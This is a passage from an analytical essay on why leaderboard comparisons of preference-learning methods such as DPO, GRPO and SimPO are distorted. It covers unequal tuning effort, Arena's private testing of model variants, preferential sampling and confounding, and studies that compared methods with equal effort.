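The number of attempts is harder to interpret when good settings for one model and dataset transfer poorly to others. Two hundred attempts with DPO, spread over twenty combinations of model and dataset, may work more like twenty searches of ten attempts each than one search of two hundred. All two hundred still count toward DPO's best score on a leaderboard, but any one developer may know less about good settings than the total suggests.

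### Cheap attempts and badly chosen winners

Partial runs can let a team try more configurations than its number of full runs suggests. After 600 updates, about 30% of training, the ranking of configurations already resembled the final one. On the combined score, the correlation between the two rankings was between 0.85 and 0.90 for the three smaller Qwen3 models, 0.76 at 8 billion parameters and 0.63 at 14 billion. At 4 billion, the leading configuration at that point was also the best at the end, whereas using the best shared settings from the 1.7-billion model would have given almost the worst result.

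A developer with enough compute for ten full runs could take 24 configurations through 30% of training and finish only the best four. Counting finished models would give four attempts and counting compute would give ten, but the developer would have tried 24 configurations. Early stopping is risky, though. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, the correlation on the chat tests fell to 0.08 about a fifth of the way through training and recovered to 0.72 by 30%.

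A family's best score also depends on how people choose among attempts. The formula for the expected best assumes that they pick the winner by the score the leaderboard reports. It takes less work to pick the model with the lowest validation loss, the DPO loss on comparisons held back from training. Mahadik and colleagues found that this loss was a poor guide to the combined chat score. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.18 when pooled over the Qwen3 sizes, and at 0.6 billion parameters the configuration with the lowest loss was the worst one.

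If the measure used to select the best attempt has a correlation $\rho$ with the leaderboard score, and both are normally distributed, the expected gain falls to $\rho \sigma e_n$. With a correlation near 0.18, selecting from fifty attempts would gain about 0.4 standard deviations, less than the 0.56 gained by selecting from two attempts using the leaderboard score itself. A family can therefore receive a lot of effort and gain little on the leaderboard if the people tuning it used a measure only weakly correlated with the leaderboard score.

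The best learning rate also depends on the leaderboard. At 4 billion parameters, the best rate for the static tests was five times the best rate for the chat tests. If a family's users tuned for chat, less of their effort is relevant to a leaderboard of mathematics or science questions, even if they made many attempts in total.

Choosing attempts well can also raise a family's best score. Mahadik and colleagues used their finished runs to simulate several search strategies, including some that learn from earlier results. With time for only about two full runs, none did detectably better than random choice. With eight times as much time, the most consistent strategy beat random choice under all four methods they used to estimate results between measured settings. A large budget may therefore raise the best score slightly more than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

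All of this evidence comes from DPO, so it shows that search matters within that method but not whether PPO or GRPO would benefit more or less from tuning.

### Private testing on Arena

Arena lets a developer make many attempts and publish one. The developer enters an unreleased model under a codename, visitors vote on its answers, and the developer sees the score privately before deciding what to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied how much developers used this option and what they could gain from it. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as they acknowledged.

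For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers collected 5,864 battles, Arena's term for a pair of anonymous answers, between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had trained them. In the weeks before Meta released Llama 4, the main leaderboard had 27 codenamed variants that the researchers traced to Meta. A separate leaderboard for image understanding had 16 more. They also traced 10 variants to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from academic laboratories. According to the conference version of the paper, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

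The researchers could not see the private scores, so they simulated how the best score in a family of variants with an average Arena score of 1200 would rise as the number of variants grew. Their paper gives two inconsistent results for the gain, about 100 points for 10 variants in the summary of findings and about 50 points for 20 in the main text and appendix. The gain depends heavily on the assumed spread of scores. By the formula for $e_n$, the first result requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

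Singh and colleagues also ran a small test on Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them.

### The operators' reply

LMArena's rebuttal, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, puts the gain from private testing at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain fades towards zero as new votes arrive. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that LMArena used real Arena data to simulate repeated submissions of an identical model. The note objects that the simulation it responds to mixed luck with real differences between variants. It counts only luck as a bias, since "helping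 select the best model is part of a benchmark's job".

The operators also pointed out that the margins of error on the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B overlapped, and they were right to call the 17-point gap ordinary noise. If the published margins, roughly 20 points either way, are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. The 38-point gap between the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B is a little over two standard errors, so it is more likely to be a real difference, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

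The two sides nearly agree on how much a lab gains by testing identical variants. In an appendix, *The Leaderboard Illusion* calculates that a model's score has a standard error of 6.34 points after 3,000 votes, and that picking the best of 50 identical variants would add 17.7 points. The calculation approximates $e_n$ as $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, which is common but too high for small $n$. At $n = 50$, the approximation gives 2.80, while the exact value is 2.25. Using the exact value reduces the gain to about 14 points, close to the operators' 11.

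The results diverge when the variants really differ. The same appendix considers a standard deviation of 20 points in true quality between variants, a figure chosen for illustration. Applying the exact $e_n$ to both cases, and splitting luck from real differences as in the example of family C, gives:

| Best of 50 variants, 3,000 votes each | Expected lead over the average variant | Part due to luck | Part that new votes leave in place |
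|---|---|---|---|
| Identical variants | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Variants that differ, standard deviation 20 | 47 | 4 | 43 |

For 27 variants, the number traced to Meta, the leads would be about 13 and 42 points. The operators' simulation sets the true differences between variants to zero, so it shows that the effect of luck is small and temporary, but not that private testing brings little advantage. Singh and colleagues established that some developers tested many more variants than others and that this could bring a lasting advantage. They did not establish the size of that advantage, because nobody outside the companies and Arena knows how much the variants differed. The 295-point range within DPO shows that settings can produce large differences, but a company's final candidates are presumably much closer together than models trained at the extremes of a deliberately wide grid.

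Whether the lasting part counts as bias depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone choosing a chatbot benefits when a developer tries 27 versions and releases the best, so the operators have the better argument in that case. But the score would mislead someone comparing companies or training methods, because a rival allowed only one or two variants might have done as well with 27. New votes can't settle that comparison because they measure only the variant the developer released.

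Private testing can also improve the next round of variants. Singh and colleagues found that going from one variant to three raised the share of prompts they could collect from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned models on different data mixtures and found that raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena's operators replied that Arena-Hard uses no human votes, so the result is weak evidence about scores on Arena itself. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain. But if developers learn from the votes and prompts, their attempts are not independent, and the benefit of making many attempts could be larger than the formula gives.

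### What Arena changed afterwards

The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues described an unstated policy that favoured certain companies. The operators answered that any provider could test variants if there was capacity, and that LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, had published rules for unreleased models in March 2024. Those rules did describe anonymous testing, private results and withdrawal by the provider. However, the operators also promised to say explicitly in a future version that providers could test several variants, which suggests that the original had not made this clear.

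They also promised to mark a model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes after release, if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag for any model tested anonymously before release, however many variants the developer had tested. The tag stays until the model has "enough fresh votes", but Arena doesn't say how many that is.

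Arena still allows private selection. Its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets developers test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its score has settled. A later, undated policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and limiting the number of variants, perhaps to three at a time. Neither policy does so, beyond making tests "subject to our system's constraints". Arena presents the codenamed models as a chance for the public to influence which versions companies release.

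The policies also require at least 1,000 votes before a score counts as stable, although they say models typically receive more. At 1,000 votes the standard error is about 11 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would lead by about 25 points by luck alone. If Arena keeps the old votes in the calculation, new votes gradually dilute this luck. A 14-point lead from 3,000 votes would fall to 7 points after 3,000 new votes and to under 4 after 9,000. The preliminary tag alerts readers to the part of the lead that new votes dilute, but it doesn't show how many variants the developer tried, which readers would need to know to estimate the part that remains.

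## Why attempts follow popularity, and what this does to comparisons

Unlike private attempts, submissions are visible, so counting them is a reasonable way to start judging how unevenly people spread their effort.

### Who submits what

The paper behind *RewardBench* evaluated about 75 models in 2024 and noted that developers had released more DPO models than classifiers, the purpose-built reward models that output a score. It gives no totals by type. Its table of the 20 best open models allows a rough count, based on the models' names and what is known about their training:

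| Type | Entries in the top 20 | Places | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 8 | 1–7 and 9 | 89.0 |
| DPO model | 9 | 8, 10, 13–18 and 20 | 77.4 |
| Generative judge (a language model that picks the better answer) | 3 | 11, 12 and 19 | 75.4 |

DPO has the most entries, nine, but none of the top seven places, so popularity does not guarantee a win. Most of these DPO models are chat models that developers built to give good answers and that the leaderboard's operators later scored as reward models. The nine entries therefore overstate how often developers tried to build a good reward model with DPO. A count of submissions measures relevant effort only if the developers were aiming at what the leaderboard tests.

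The top classifiers on RewardBench came from a small group of developers. *reWordBench* (2025), a study of how easily small changes to the input mislead reward models, started with the ten best classifiers as of 2 December 2024 and dropped three because the list also included a newer version from the same series. Judging by their names, the original ten came from five uploaders. Of the ten, four came from one company, Skywork, and seven were built on Meta's Llama models. The ten entries are therefore closer to five groups improving their own earlier work, mostly from the same starting point, than to ten independent successes.

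More recent counts are hard to make. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) still describes most of RewardBench's top performers as classifiers, but gives no number. The database entry for the newer benchmark by Malik and colleagues has no breakdown by type. Type labels would only partly help, because RewardBench's DPO label also covers models trained with KTO. A proper count would need the training method, base model and data for each row, as well as the attempts that nobody submitted.

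Nobody seems to have published a tally of the methods in recent papers' comparison tables either. The closest source is Li's list of algorithms, which shows how many variants people have invented but not how often anyone has run them.

Better records exist for SWE-bench, a benchmark on which AI systems try to fix real bugs in open-source software. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, classified every entry on two of its leaderboards up to September 2025. Lite, which has 300 tasks, had 79 entries, and Verified, which has 500 human-checked tasks, had 133. Three universities submitting on their own supplied 39 of the Verified entries. Their best score was 67.6%, while the best overall was 76.8%. On Lite, 39 entries used only one language model, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or GPT-4.

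Many of the later, lower-scoring entries on Verified ran a single system, mini-SWE-agent, with different language models, which is a useful way to compare the models. The large number of university entries therefore does not reflect an unusually determined search for the top score. As with the DPO models on RewardBench, counting each row as another try at first place would overestimate the effort.

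### What attracts attempts

A method's most obvious attraction is that it needs less compute. The RewardBench paper attributes the abundance of DPO models partly to their lower computing needs, and also mentions existing software and suitable datasets. Liu and colleagues credit DPO's rapid uptake to its efficiency and theoretical elegance.

Published settings further reduce the effort of trying a popular method. After Zephyr's success, other developers could copy its recipe, which finished with DPO on the UltraFeedback dataset. RewardBench lists five models of about 7 billion parameters that used DPO on this dataset as their last stage. Three are Hugging Face's own Zephyr models and two come from Ai2, and the five are built on several base models. Each copy made the next one easier, because the next developer could start from working code and a learning rate known to be reasonable. The first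 users of a neglected method don't have these, so they are more likely to get a poor result and give up.

Imitation alone can make effort very uneven. Suppose two families start with one attempt each, and every newcomer picks an earlier attempt at random, without looking at the scores, and uses the same family. This is called a Pólya urn. After many newcomers, every split between the families is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one family ends up with at least three quarters of the attempts. If the families are equally good and 100 attempts split 75 to 25, the expected best score is about 0.4 standard deviations higher for the family with more attempts.

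Researchers do look at scores, but they may give more weight to their peers' recommendations. In the interviews by Sadeghi and colleagues, seven of the eight researchers chose language models mainly on the recommendation of peers, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards. One had picked ChatGPT because it was the first model to become popular in the lab. Several waited for others to adopt a new model before trying it, and those who found a satisfactory model tended to keep using it in later projects.

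Rankings still had some influence, especially in natural language processing, the field that produces most preference-learning research. All three researchers from that field said reviewers expected comparisons with state-of-the-art models. One said they were "heavily biased with the literature because I need to compare". Popular methods therefore get extra attempts as baselines, although those runs may get little tuning. But one researcher looked for new work in areas where existing models did badly. The interviews were about choosing models rather than training methods, and eight people are too few to estimate how common any of this is.

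Developers' attention can shift quickly, as it did from SWE-bench Lite to SWE-bench Verified. Lite gained entries faster until mid-September 2024, a month after OpenAI announced Verified. Two months later each had 41 entries, and during 2025 people largely stopped submitting to Lite. The study's newest Lite entry dates from 27 June 2025. Verified left out tasks that its reviewers considered too hard or unsolvable, and its median score was 46.6%, compared with 32% on Lite. Developers may have preferred the cleaner test, the higher scores or the larger audience. Martinez and Franch did not test these explanations, or whether a high rank led others to copy the winner.

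AI systems now do some of this research, and they may add to the concentration. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models tested on tasks from the research group Epoch AI reused existing ideas and relied on first attempts when the tasks involved research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes another Epoch AI test, in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one. The best achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Agents can make attempts cheaply, but many of those attempts may go to families that are already popular unless someone tells the agents to try neglected methods.

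### When effort follows merit

The reasons given so far for uneven effort mostly have little to do with which method is better, but attempts can also go to a family because people expect it to score well. Statisticians call this preferential sampling, which *Geostatistical Inference under Preferential Sampling* (Diggle, Menezes and Su, 2010) defines as a statistical dependence between the places people sample and the quantity they measure there. In the paper's example, mineral exploration, geologists drill where they expect rich ore, so the average of their samples will overstate how much ore the whole region holds.

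They modelled the dependence with one extra number. In a version for method families, the expected number of attempts is

$$\mathbb{E}[n_f] = \exp(a + b\,m_f)$$

where $m_f$ is the family's merit, here its true mean score, $a$ sets the overall level of activity, and $b$ is how strongly effort follows merit. If $b$ is zero, attempts carry no information about merit. If $b$ is positive, a shortage of attempts is itself a sign of a weak family.

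This makes preferential sampling harder to correct for than effort that depends only on, say, price. When effort depends only on price, an analyst who knows the number of attempts and the distribution of scores can work out what each family would achieve with equal numbers of attempts. With preferential sampling, the analyst must also know $b$, which is difficult to estimate because the neglected families have the fewest scores and people may have neglected them for reasons unrelated to merit. Two analysts who assume different values of $b$ could therefore disagree about whether a family with five attempts is bad or just unpopular.

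Effort can also follow early scores that were only lucky. Suppose two families are equally good, and every score is a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each family gets one attempt. The community then makes nine more attempts with whichever family scored higher, and publishes everything. These are invented conditions, but the expected results follow exactly:

| | Early leader, 10 attempts | Other family, 1 attempt | Gap |
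|---|---|---|---|
| Expected average | 0.06 | −0.56 | 0.62 |
| Expected best | 1.59 | −0.56 | 2.15 |
| Expected best if a coin toss had chosen who got the extra nine | 1.54 | 0 | 1.54 |

The higher of two draws averages 0.56 and the lower averages −0.56. After nine more attempts with a mean of zero, the leading family's expected average falls to 0.056, while the other family's stays at −0.56 because it has no further attempts. The leader's best score is also the highest of all eleven draws, because the other family's only score was lower than the leader's first.

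Adjusting for the number of attempts would not remove the gap. The expected best of ten ordinary draws is 1.54, so subtracting that from the leader's 1.59 leaves 0.05. The other family's single draw needs no adjustment, so its score is still −0.56. The two identical families still appear 0.6 standard deviations apart because which family got more attempts depended on the scores.

Nie and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias and How to Correct for It*, proved a general version of the result for averages. They showed that the average of each option's results tends to fall below its true mean under two conditions. The first is that people are more likely to sample an option again when its average so far is higher. The second is that when people pass over an option, its results do not affect which other option they choose.

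A short calculation shows why. As long as people must decide whether to make an attempt before they see its score, the sum of a family's scores has an expected value of $\mu\,\mathbb{E}[N]$, where $\mu$ is the true mean and $N$ is the number of attempts. Writing that sum as the average score $\bar S$ times $N$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar S] - \mu = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\bar S, N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}$$

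When families with high averages receive more attempts, the covariance is positive, so the bias is negative. In the example, each family is equally likely to become the leader, so its average over the two possibilities is halfway between 0.06 and −0.56, or about −0.25. Both families look worse than they are, but the one that loses the first round looks much worse.

This is compatible with the mining example, where the average was too high, because the two averages measure different things. The geologists pool samples from rich and poor places, and most of the samples come from the rich ones. An average over all submissions on a leaderboard would overstate the typical family's score for the same reason. Nie and colleagues' result is about the average within one family. Adaptive effort can therefore lower a family's average while raising its best score.

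If all the early scores are on record in order, the comparison in this example is easy to fix by using only the two first attempts. The expected gap between them is zero because nobody had yet reacted to any score. This discards nine of the eleven results, but more careful statistical methods can use them all. Leaderboards rarely allow either approach. The scores that guided people may have come from private tests or a colleague's unpublished runs, and a submission date does not show when a developer first tried the method.

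### Newer models, better data and stronger teams

Popular methods also tend to be paired with better models and data, because a developer with a new base model and a good dataset will probably try an established method first. The method then gets credit for the effects of the model and the data, a problem statisticians call confounding. Extra attempts with the neglected method would not fix this if they all used older models and datasets.

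A model's base model, training data and size can matter as much as the alignment method. Five similar DPO models on RewardBench all finished with the same method and dataset, but their scores range from 66.4 to 73.4, and they differed in base model and earlier fine-tuning. Zephyr-alpha and Zephyr-beta differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data, yet alpha scored 74.3 on safety and beta scored 61.0. Within one series, DPO scores rose with model size, from 71.7 at 7 billion parameters to 76.1 at 70 billion. The leaderboard's top three models were all built on Llama 3, which was then new, and the RewardBench paper associates high scores with recent base models and datasets.

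Classifiers lead DPO models on RewardBench, but one comparison that held the preference data fixed reversed that order. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models notice subtle errors and ignore differences in style. It compared pairs of classifiers and DPO models from the same series, trained on the same preference data, across four datasets. The classifiers scored between 52.2 and 60.1, and the DPO models did better. This suggests that classifiers may owe some of their lead on RewardBench to newer data and base models. But the two benchmarks test different things, so it is also possible that each type of model is better at a different test.

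Missing documentation can add a bias against DPO. A DPO model's implicit reward depends on its reference model, and some developers do not say which one they used. When RewardBench scored 14 DPO models without a reference, their average scores fell by 4.5 to 18 points. Using a similar but wrong reference reduced performance to around random guessing. A well-trained DPO model can therefore score low because its training was poorly documented.

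Skill and timing are harder to separate. On SWE-bench Verified, the median entry from a small company resolved 53.2% of tasks, compared with 36.4% for academic entries. The companies may have had better engineers, newer models, or both. The ten entries that relied on Claude 4 Sonnet alone had a median of 71%. Martinez and Franch raise a similar concern about SWE-bench Lite, where academic groups made most of the early submissions, when scores were low. Comparing the two groups without accounting for submission date would make the academics look less capable than they were.

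A small example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose one family is popular and the other neglected, and people try both on an older and a newer base model. All the numbers are invented:

| | Older base model | Newer base model | Average over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular family | 10 attempts, mean 50 | 90 attempts, mean 60 | 59 |
| Neglected family | 40 attempts, mean 51 | 10 attempts, mean 61 | 53 |

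The neglected family scores one point higher on each base model but six points lower overall, because four fifths of its attempts used the older model. If the analyst weights the base models equally, the neglected family leads, with an average of 56 against 55.

### Two conditions for a correction

This reweighting works only under two conditions, and any other correction based on recorded factors needs some form of them too. A setting here is a combination of those factors, such as base model, dataset and year.

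1. Every family must have some attempts in every setting. In symbols, $n_f(z) > 0$ for each family $f$ and setting $z$. Statisticians call this overlap or positivity.
2. Within a setting, effort must be independent of merit. Once the recorded factors are fixed, the number of attempts a family received must tell the analyst nothing more about how good it is. The usual name is no unmeasured confounding.

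Suppose nobody had made the ten attempts with the neglected family on the newer base model. The leaderboard would then have no results for that combination, and reweighting the other results could not show how the family performs there. An analyst could assume that the family's one-point lead on the older model carries over, but that would be a guess, and the poor transfer of DPO settings between models is a reason to doubt it.

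The second condition can fail even when every cell of the table is full. Suppose the neglected family's ten attempts on the newer model came from an unusually skilled laboratory, which gets three more points out of any method. With ordinary users, the family would score 58 on that model and be two points behind instead of one point ahead. Recording the laboratory could fix this, but only if the same laboratory, or one equally skilled, had also tried the popular family. Recording more factors therefore makes the second condition easier to believe, but it also makes the first harder to meet because it divides the attempts among more settings.

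Public leaderboards probably fail both conditions fairly often. Small teams mostly use cheap methods, some expensive methods may hardly appear outside large companies, and none of the tables discussed here record skill. The first condition can be checked if the labels are good. The second can't, because the leaderboard's scores cannot show whether an unrecorded factor influenced who tried what. Assigning attempts by a plan made in advance would satisfy the second condition without measuring skill or enthusiasm.

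### The case for following promising results

Some of this concentration is reasonable. People who want a good model have reason to put more effort into methods that look promising, and early scores are real evidence, though noisy.

Suppose one family really is better than another, by one standard deviation. There are 11 attempts to make, and a model counts as good if it scores at least two standard deviations above the weaker family's mean. The better family then has a 15.9% chance of success on each attempt, and the weaker one 2.3%. Here are three ways to spend the attempts, again with invented numbers:

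| Plan | Expected number of good models | Chance that the weaker family has the higher average when people choose or compare |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt each, then nine with the leader | 1.32 | 24% |
| Four attempts each, then three with the leader | 1.17 | 8% |
| Five with one family and six with the other, assigned at random | 1.00 | 5% |

Following the leader after a single attempt produces about a third more good models than an even split, but it abandons the better family almost a quarter of the time. That risk may well be worth taking for a laboratory that needs one good model, but the strategy is a bad way to find out which family is better. Unfortunately, it is probably the strategy that leaderboard data most resemble.

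Popularity can also make a method more useful. Tested code, known settings and colleagues who already know the common mistakes can help a newcomer get better results from ten attempts. That advantage is real for the newcomer, but it isn't a property of the algorithm, because a rival might gain just as much from the same support.

The argument for following early results is weakest when the first attempts use poor settings. The example assumes that a family's first score is a fair sample of the scores it can reach. DPO started slowly, so if researchers had worked only on the leading method in the summer of 2023, they might have dropped DPO.

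## What comparisons with equal effort have found

One remedy for uneven effort is for a single team to run all the methods with the same effort and compare the results. Several teams have done this since 2024. But "the same effort" can mean at least three things, and which method wins can depend on the meaning used.

### Identical settings, equal grids and equal compute

A study with identical settings runs every method with the same learning rate, batch size and training length. Nobody can favour a method by tuning it harder, and the study takes little compute because each method needs only one configuration. But a learning rate that suits one method may work badly for another.

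A study with equal search grids tries the same number of configurations for every method and compares the best result from each. This is equivalent to comparing the methods' budget curves at the same number of attempts. It allows for methods that need different settings, as long as the grid includes good settings for each.

An equal-compute study gives every method the same number of GPU-hours or arithmetic operations. Researchers can then try more configurations of methods that need less compute per run, or train them for longer, as a practitioner with a fixed budget could.

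The run times in Li's study show how much it matters whether methods get the same number of configurations or the same compute. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a DPO run took 0.33 GPU-hours and a GRPO run took 2.8. A grid of 27 configurations would therefore take about 9 GPU-hours for DPO and 76 for GRPO. Nine GPU-hours would be enough for only three GRPO configurations, and if scores are normally distributed, the expected best score would be about 1.15 standard deviations lower than with all 27.

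Studies that use equal compute can still divide it differently. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides the compute for GRPO between generating responses, scoring them and updating the model. A larger model uses more compute per token, so the same budget allows fewer responses or updates. Two studies could use the same amount of compute on GRPO and still test quite different things, so Wilhelm wants papers to report the split as well as the total.

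Grids of equal size can still favor some methods, because some have more settings to tune than others. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) counts one setting in DPO's loss and three in KTO's. Adding the learning rate makes two and four, so trying three values of each setting takes 9 runs for DPO and 81 for KTO. A grid of 27 runs would be more than enough for DPO but would cover only a third of KTO's combinations. Simpler algorithms do not always have fewer settings. GRPO avoids the tuning that PPO's critic needs, but *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that GRPO needs careful choices of its own, such as the number of responses per group.

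### Seventeen methods on one grid

The largest comparison with equal grids is *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Google. It reports more than 3,500 training runs on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The team counts 17 methods, although its table of win rates has 18 rows. For each method, the team varied the learning rate, the weight on the drift penalty and one method-specific setting. Most methods had three values of each, or 27 configurations. Two had only two values of the third setting, and so 18 configurations.

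The models learned to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful and harmless answers. The team selected good runs by their reward and by how closely their text matched reference text. They then compared the chosen models with the starting model on 200 prompts. These are some of the win rates with a 7-billion-parameter judge:

| Method | Summaries | Helpful and harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
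| DPO (online) | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

Spangher and colleagues name IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N as consistently the top methods. That fits GRPO, DPO and REINFORCE, but IPO barely beat the starting model on the second task and did worse there than PPO. Their best-of-N method is a form of rejection sampling.

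With 200 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of a little over 3 points, so the table cannot separate the leading methods from one another. The judge adds a further problem, because the team estimated that it was right only about 70% of the time. If its mistakes fall equally on both sides, a true win rate $w$ appears as

$$w_{\text{observed}} = 0.7w + 0.3(1-w) = 0.3 + 0.4w$$

Differences between methods would then look only 40% as large as they are. DPO's 11-point lead over PPO on summaries would correspond to a true lead of about 27 points, with a margin of error 2.5 times as large. The formula does not fit perfectly, because it implies that no method should appear to win more than 70% of the time, yet GRPO won 75%. Either chance raised GRPO's win rate or the judge's mistakes were not evenly spread.

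DPO's strong result applies only to online DPO, so a reader planning to use the ordinary offline version should not expect the same ranking.

The grid's range of learning rates may also have been too narrow for some methods. The paper lists the best configurations of 16 methods on three tasks (it counts summarisation twice, with two different reward functions). In 33 of these 48 cases, the best learning rate was the lowest in the grid. Mahadik and colleagues advise extending the range when this happens, because the real optimum may lie outside it. DPO, GRPO and both versions of REINFORCE did best at the lowest rate on all three tasks, whereas actor-critic, an older relative of PPO, did best at a middle rate each time. A wider range might therefore have helped DPO and GRPO but done little for actor-critic.

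The paper gives the learning rates in its grid as $10^{-7}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, but nine of the best configurations used $5 \times 10^{-7}$, so the team's actual grid was slightly different. The third setting tuned for PPO was the temperature, which controls how random its responses are, so the grid did not vary the limit on each update or any of the critic's settings. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating on a single algorithm might produce better results than their broad survey.

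### The same settings for everyone

Li's study instead kept the settings fixed. It covered eight algorithms and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, but ran the three reinforcement-learning algorithms only at the two smaller sizes. The main test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Li used a strict score, which counted correct answers only in the expected format, and also reported a lenient score, which counted them anywhere in the response.

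| Method | 1.5 billion parameters, strict | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.0% | not run | not run |
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

SimPO went from worst at 1.5 billion parameters to best at 7 billion, and Li concludes that small models are a poor guide to which method will work on larger ones. That may well be true, but the reversal depends heavily on formatting, which Li acknowledges as a partial cause. With lenient scoring, DPO comes first at 7 billion and SimPO comes fourth of the five methods.

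The 7-billion-parameter results call for caution for two other reasons. First, these models used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, while the smaller models in the table had all their weights trained. Li found little difference between the two approaches at 3 billion parameters but lacked the resources to run the same check at 7 billion. Second, a software bug made repeated runs of the methods that don't use reinforcement learning identical whatever the random seed. Li fixed it and repeated the 1.5-billion runs and some of the 3-billion runs, but the 7-billion scores still amount to one run per method.

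### An unsuitable setting for SimPO

Li writes that the DPO variants used their published default settings, but the appendix lists a $\beta$ of 0.1 for SimPO. *Pre-DPO* (2025) searched much higher values, 2.0 and 2.5, and *GAW-PO* (2026) took a value of 10 from SimPO's official code. SimPO's average in Li's separate study of 20 variants was 38.2%, almost the same as in the main comparison, so both experiments probably used 0.1.

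Giving DPO and SimPO the same $\beta$ does not treat them equally, because DPO multiplies $\beta$ by a sum over all the tokens in a response, while SimPO multiplies it by an average per token. For a response of 100 tokens, a $\beta$ of 0.1 on the sum has the same weight as a $\beta$ of 10 on the average.

SimPO also has a target margin, which Li set to 0.5. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, a pair reaches that margin only when the preferred response's average log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by 5, which makes its typical token about 150 times as likely. With a $\beta$ of 2.5 and a margin of 1, the typical token needs to be only about 1.5 times as likely. Li's version of SimPO therefore kept pushing nearly all pairs apart long after the usual version would have pushed much less strongly. This could explain much of SimPO's poor result at 1.5 billion parameters, but not why the same setting did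 well at 7 billion.

SimPO strongly affects the study's headline figures. On GSM8K, the gap between the best and worst of the five methods that Li also tested on MATH, a harder set of problems, was 19.3 points. Without SimPO, the gap is 8.9 points.

Methods that share a learning rate may still learn at different speeds. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that $\beta$ multiplies the size of DPO's gradient, the signal that tells the model how to change. Under plain gradient descent, lowering $\beta$ therefore slows learning as well as changing the balance between preferences and drift. Gradient size also depends on the loss function. With $\beta$ at 0.1, IPO's initial gradient with respect to the gap between responses is 200 times DPO's. Li's optimiser, AdamW, cancels most constant differences of this kind, so the practical effect is probably much smaller.

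Researchers who want common settings sometimes have to make exceptions. *GAW-PO* used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for most of its baselines but halved it for KTO, because higher rates degrade that method. SimPO's official rate was 1 × 10⁻⁶, but the model did not learn at that rate, which would have made SimPO look useless, so the researchers raised it to the common value.

### Twenty variants and five seeds

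Li also trained 20 DPO variants with five random seeds each. Eleven had higher averages than plain DPO, but none was significantly better after a Bonferroni correction. The correction divides the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons, here 19, so a variant had to reach $p < 0.0026$. Only SimPO met that threshold, and it did worse than plain DPO.

ORPO led DPO by 4.1 points ($p = 0.013$), but given how much the scores varied between seeds, the lead needed to be about 6.3 points to be significant. With eight seeds, the 4.1-point lead would have been significant if the averages and the variation had stayed the same. The paper puts the chance of detecting a 1-point difference at 80%, but that cannot be right, because plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds.

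Taken together, the variants seem to differ by more than luck would explain, although testing them one by one gives a different impression. Without the two worst, SimPO and AlphaPO, the averages of the other 18 have a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Runs of a single variant also vary by about 2.4 points, so luck alone should make five-run averages vary by only about 1.1 points. Subtracting the variance due to luck from the observed variance leaves real differences with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. This estimate assumes that the seeds were independent, which is uncertain. According to Li's appendix, 12 of the 20 variants ended with exactly the same loss on all five seeds, yet the results table shows scores varying for every variant.

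The variants therefore probably differed at these settings, though five seeds were too few to identify the better ones. The differences might not remain if each variant were tuned. Li argues that such tuning would probably not change the conclusion, but the study did not test this.

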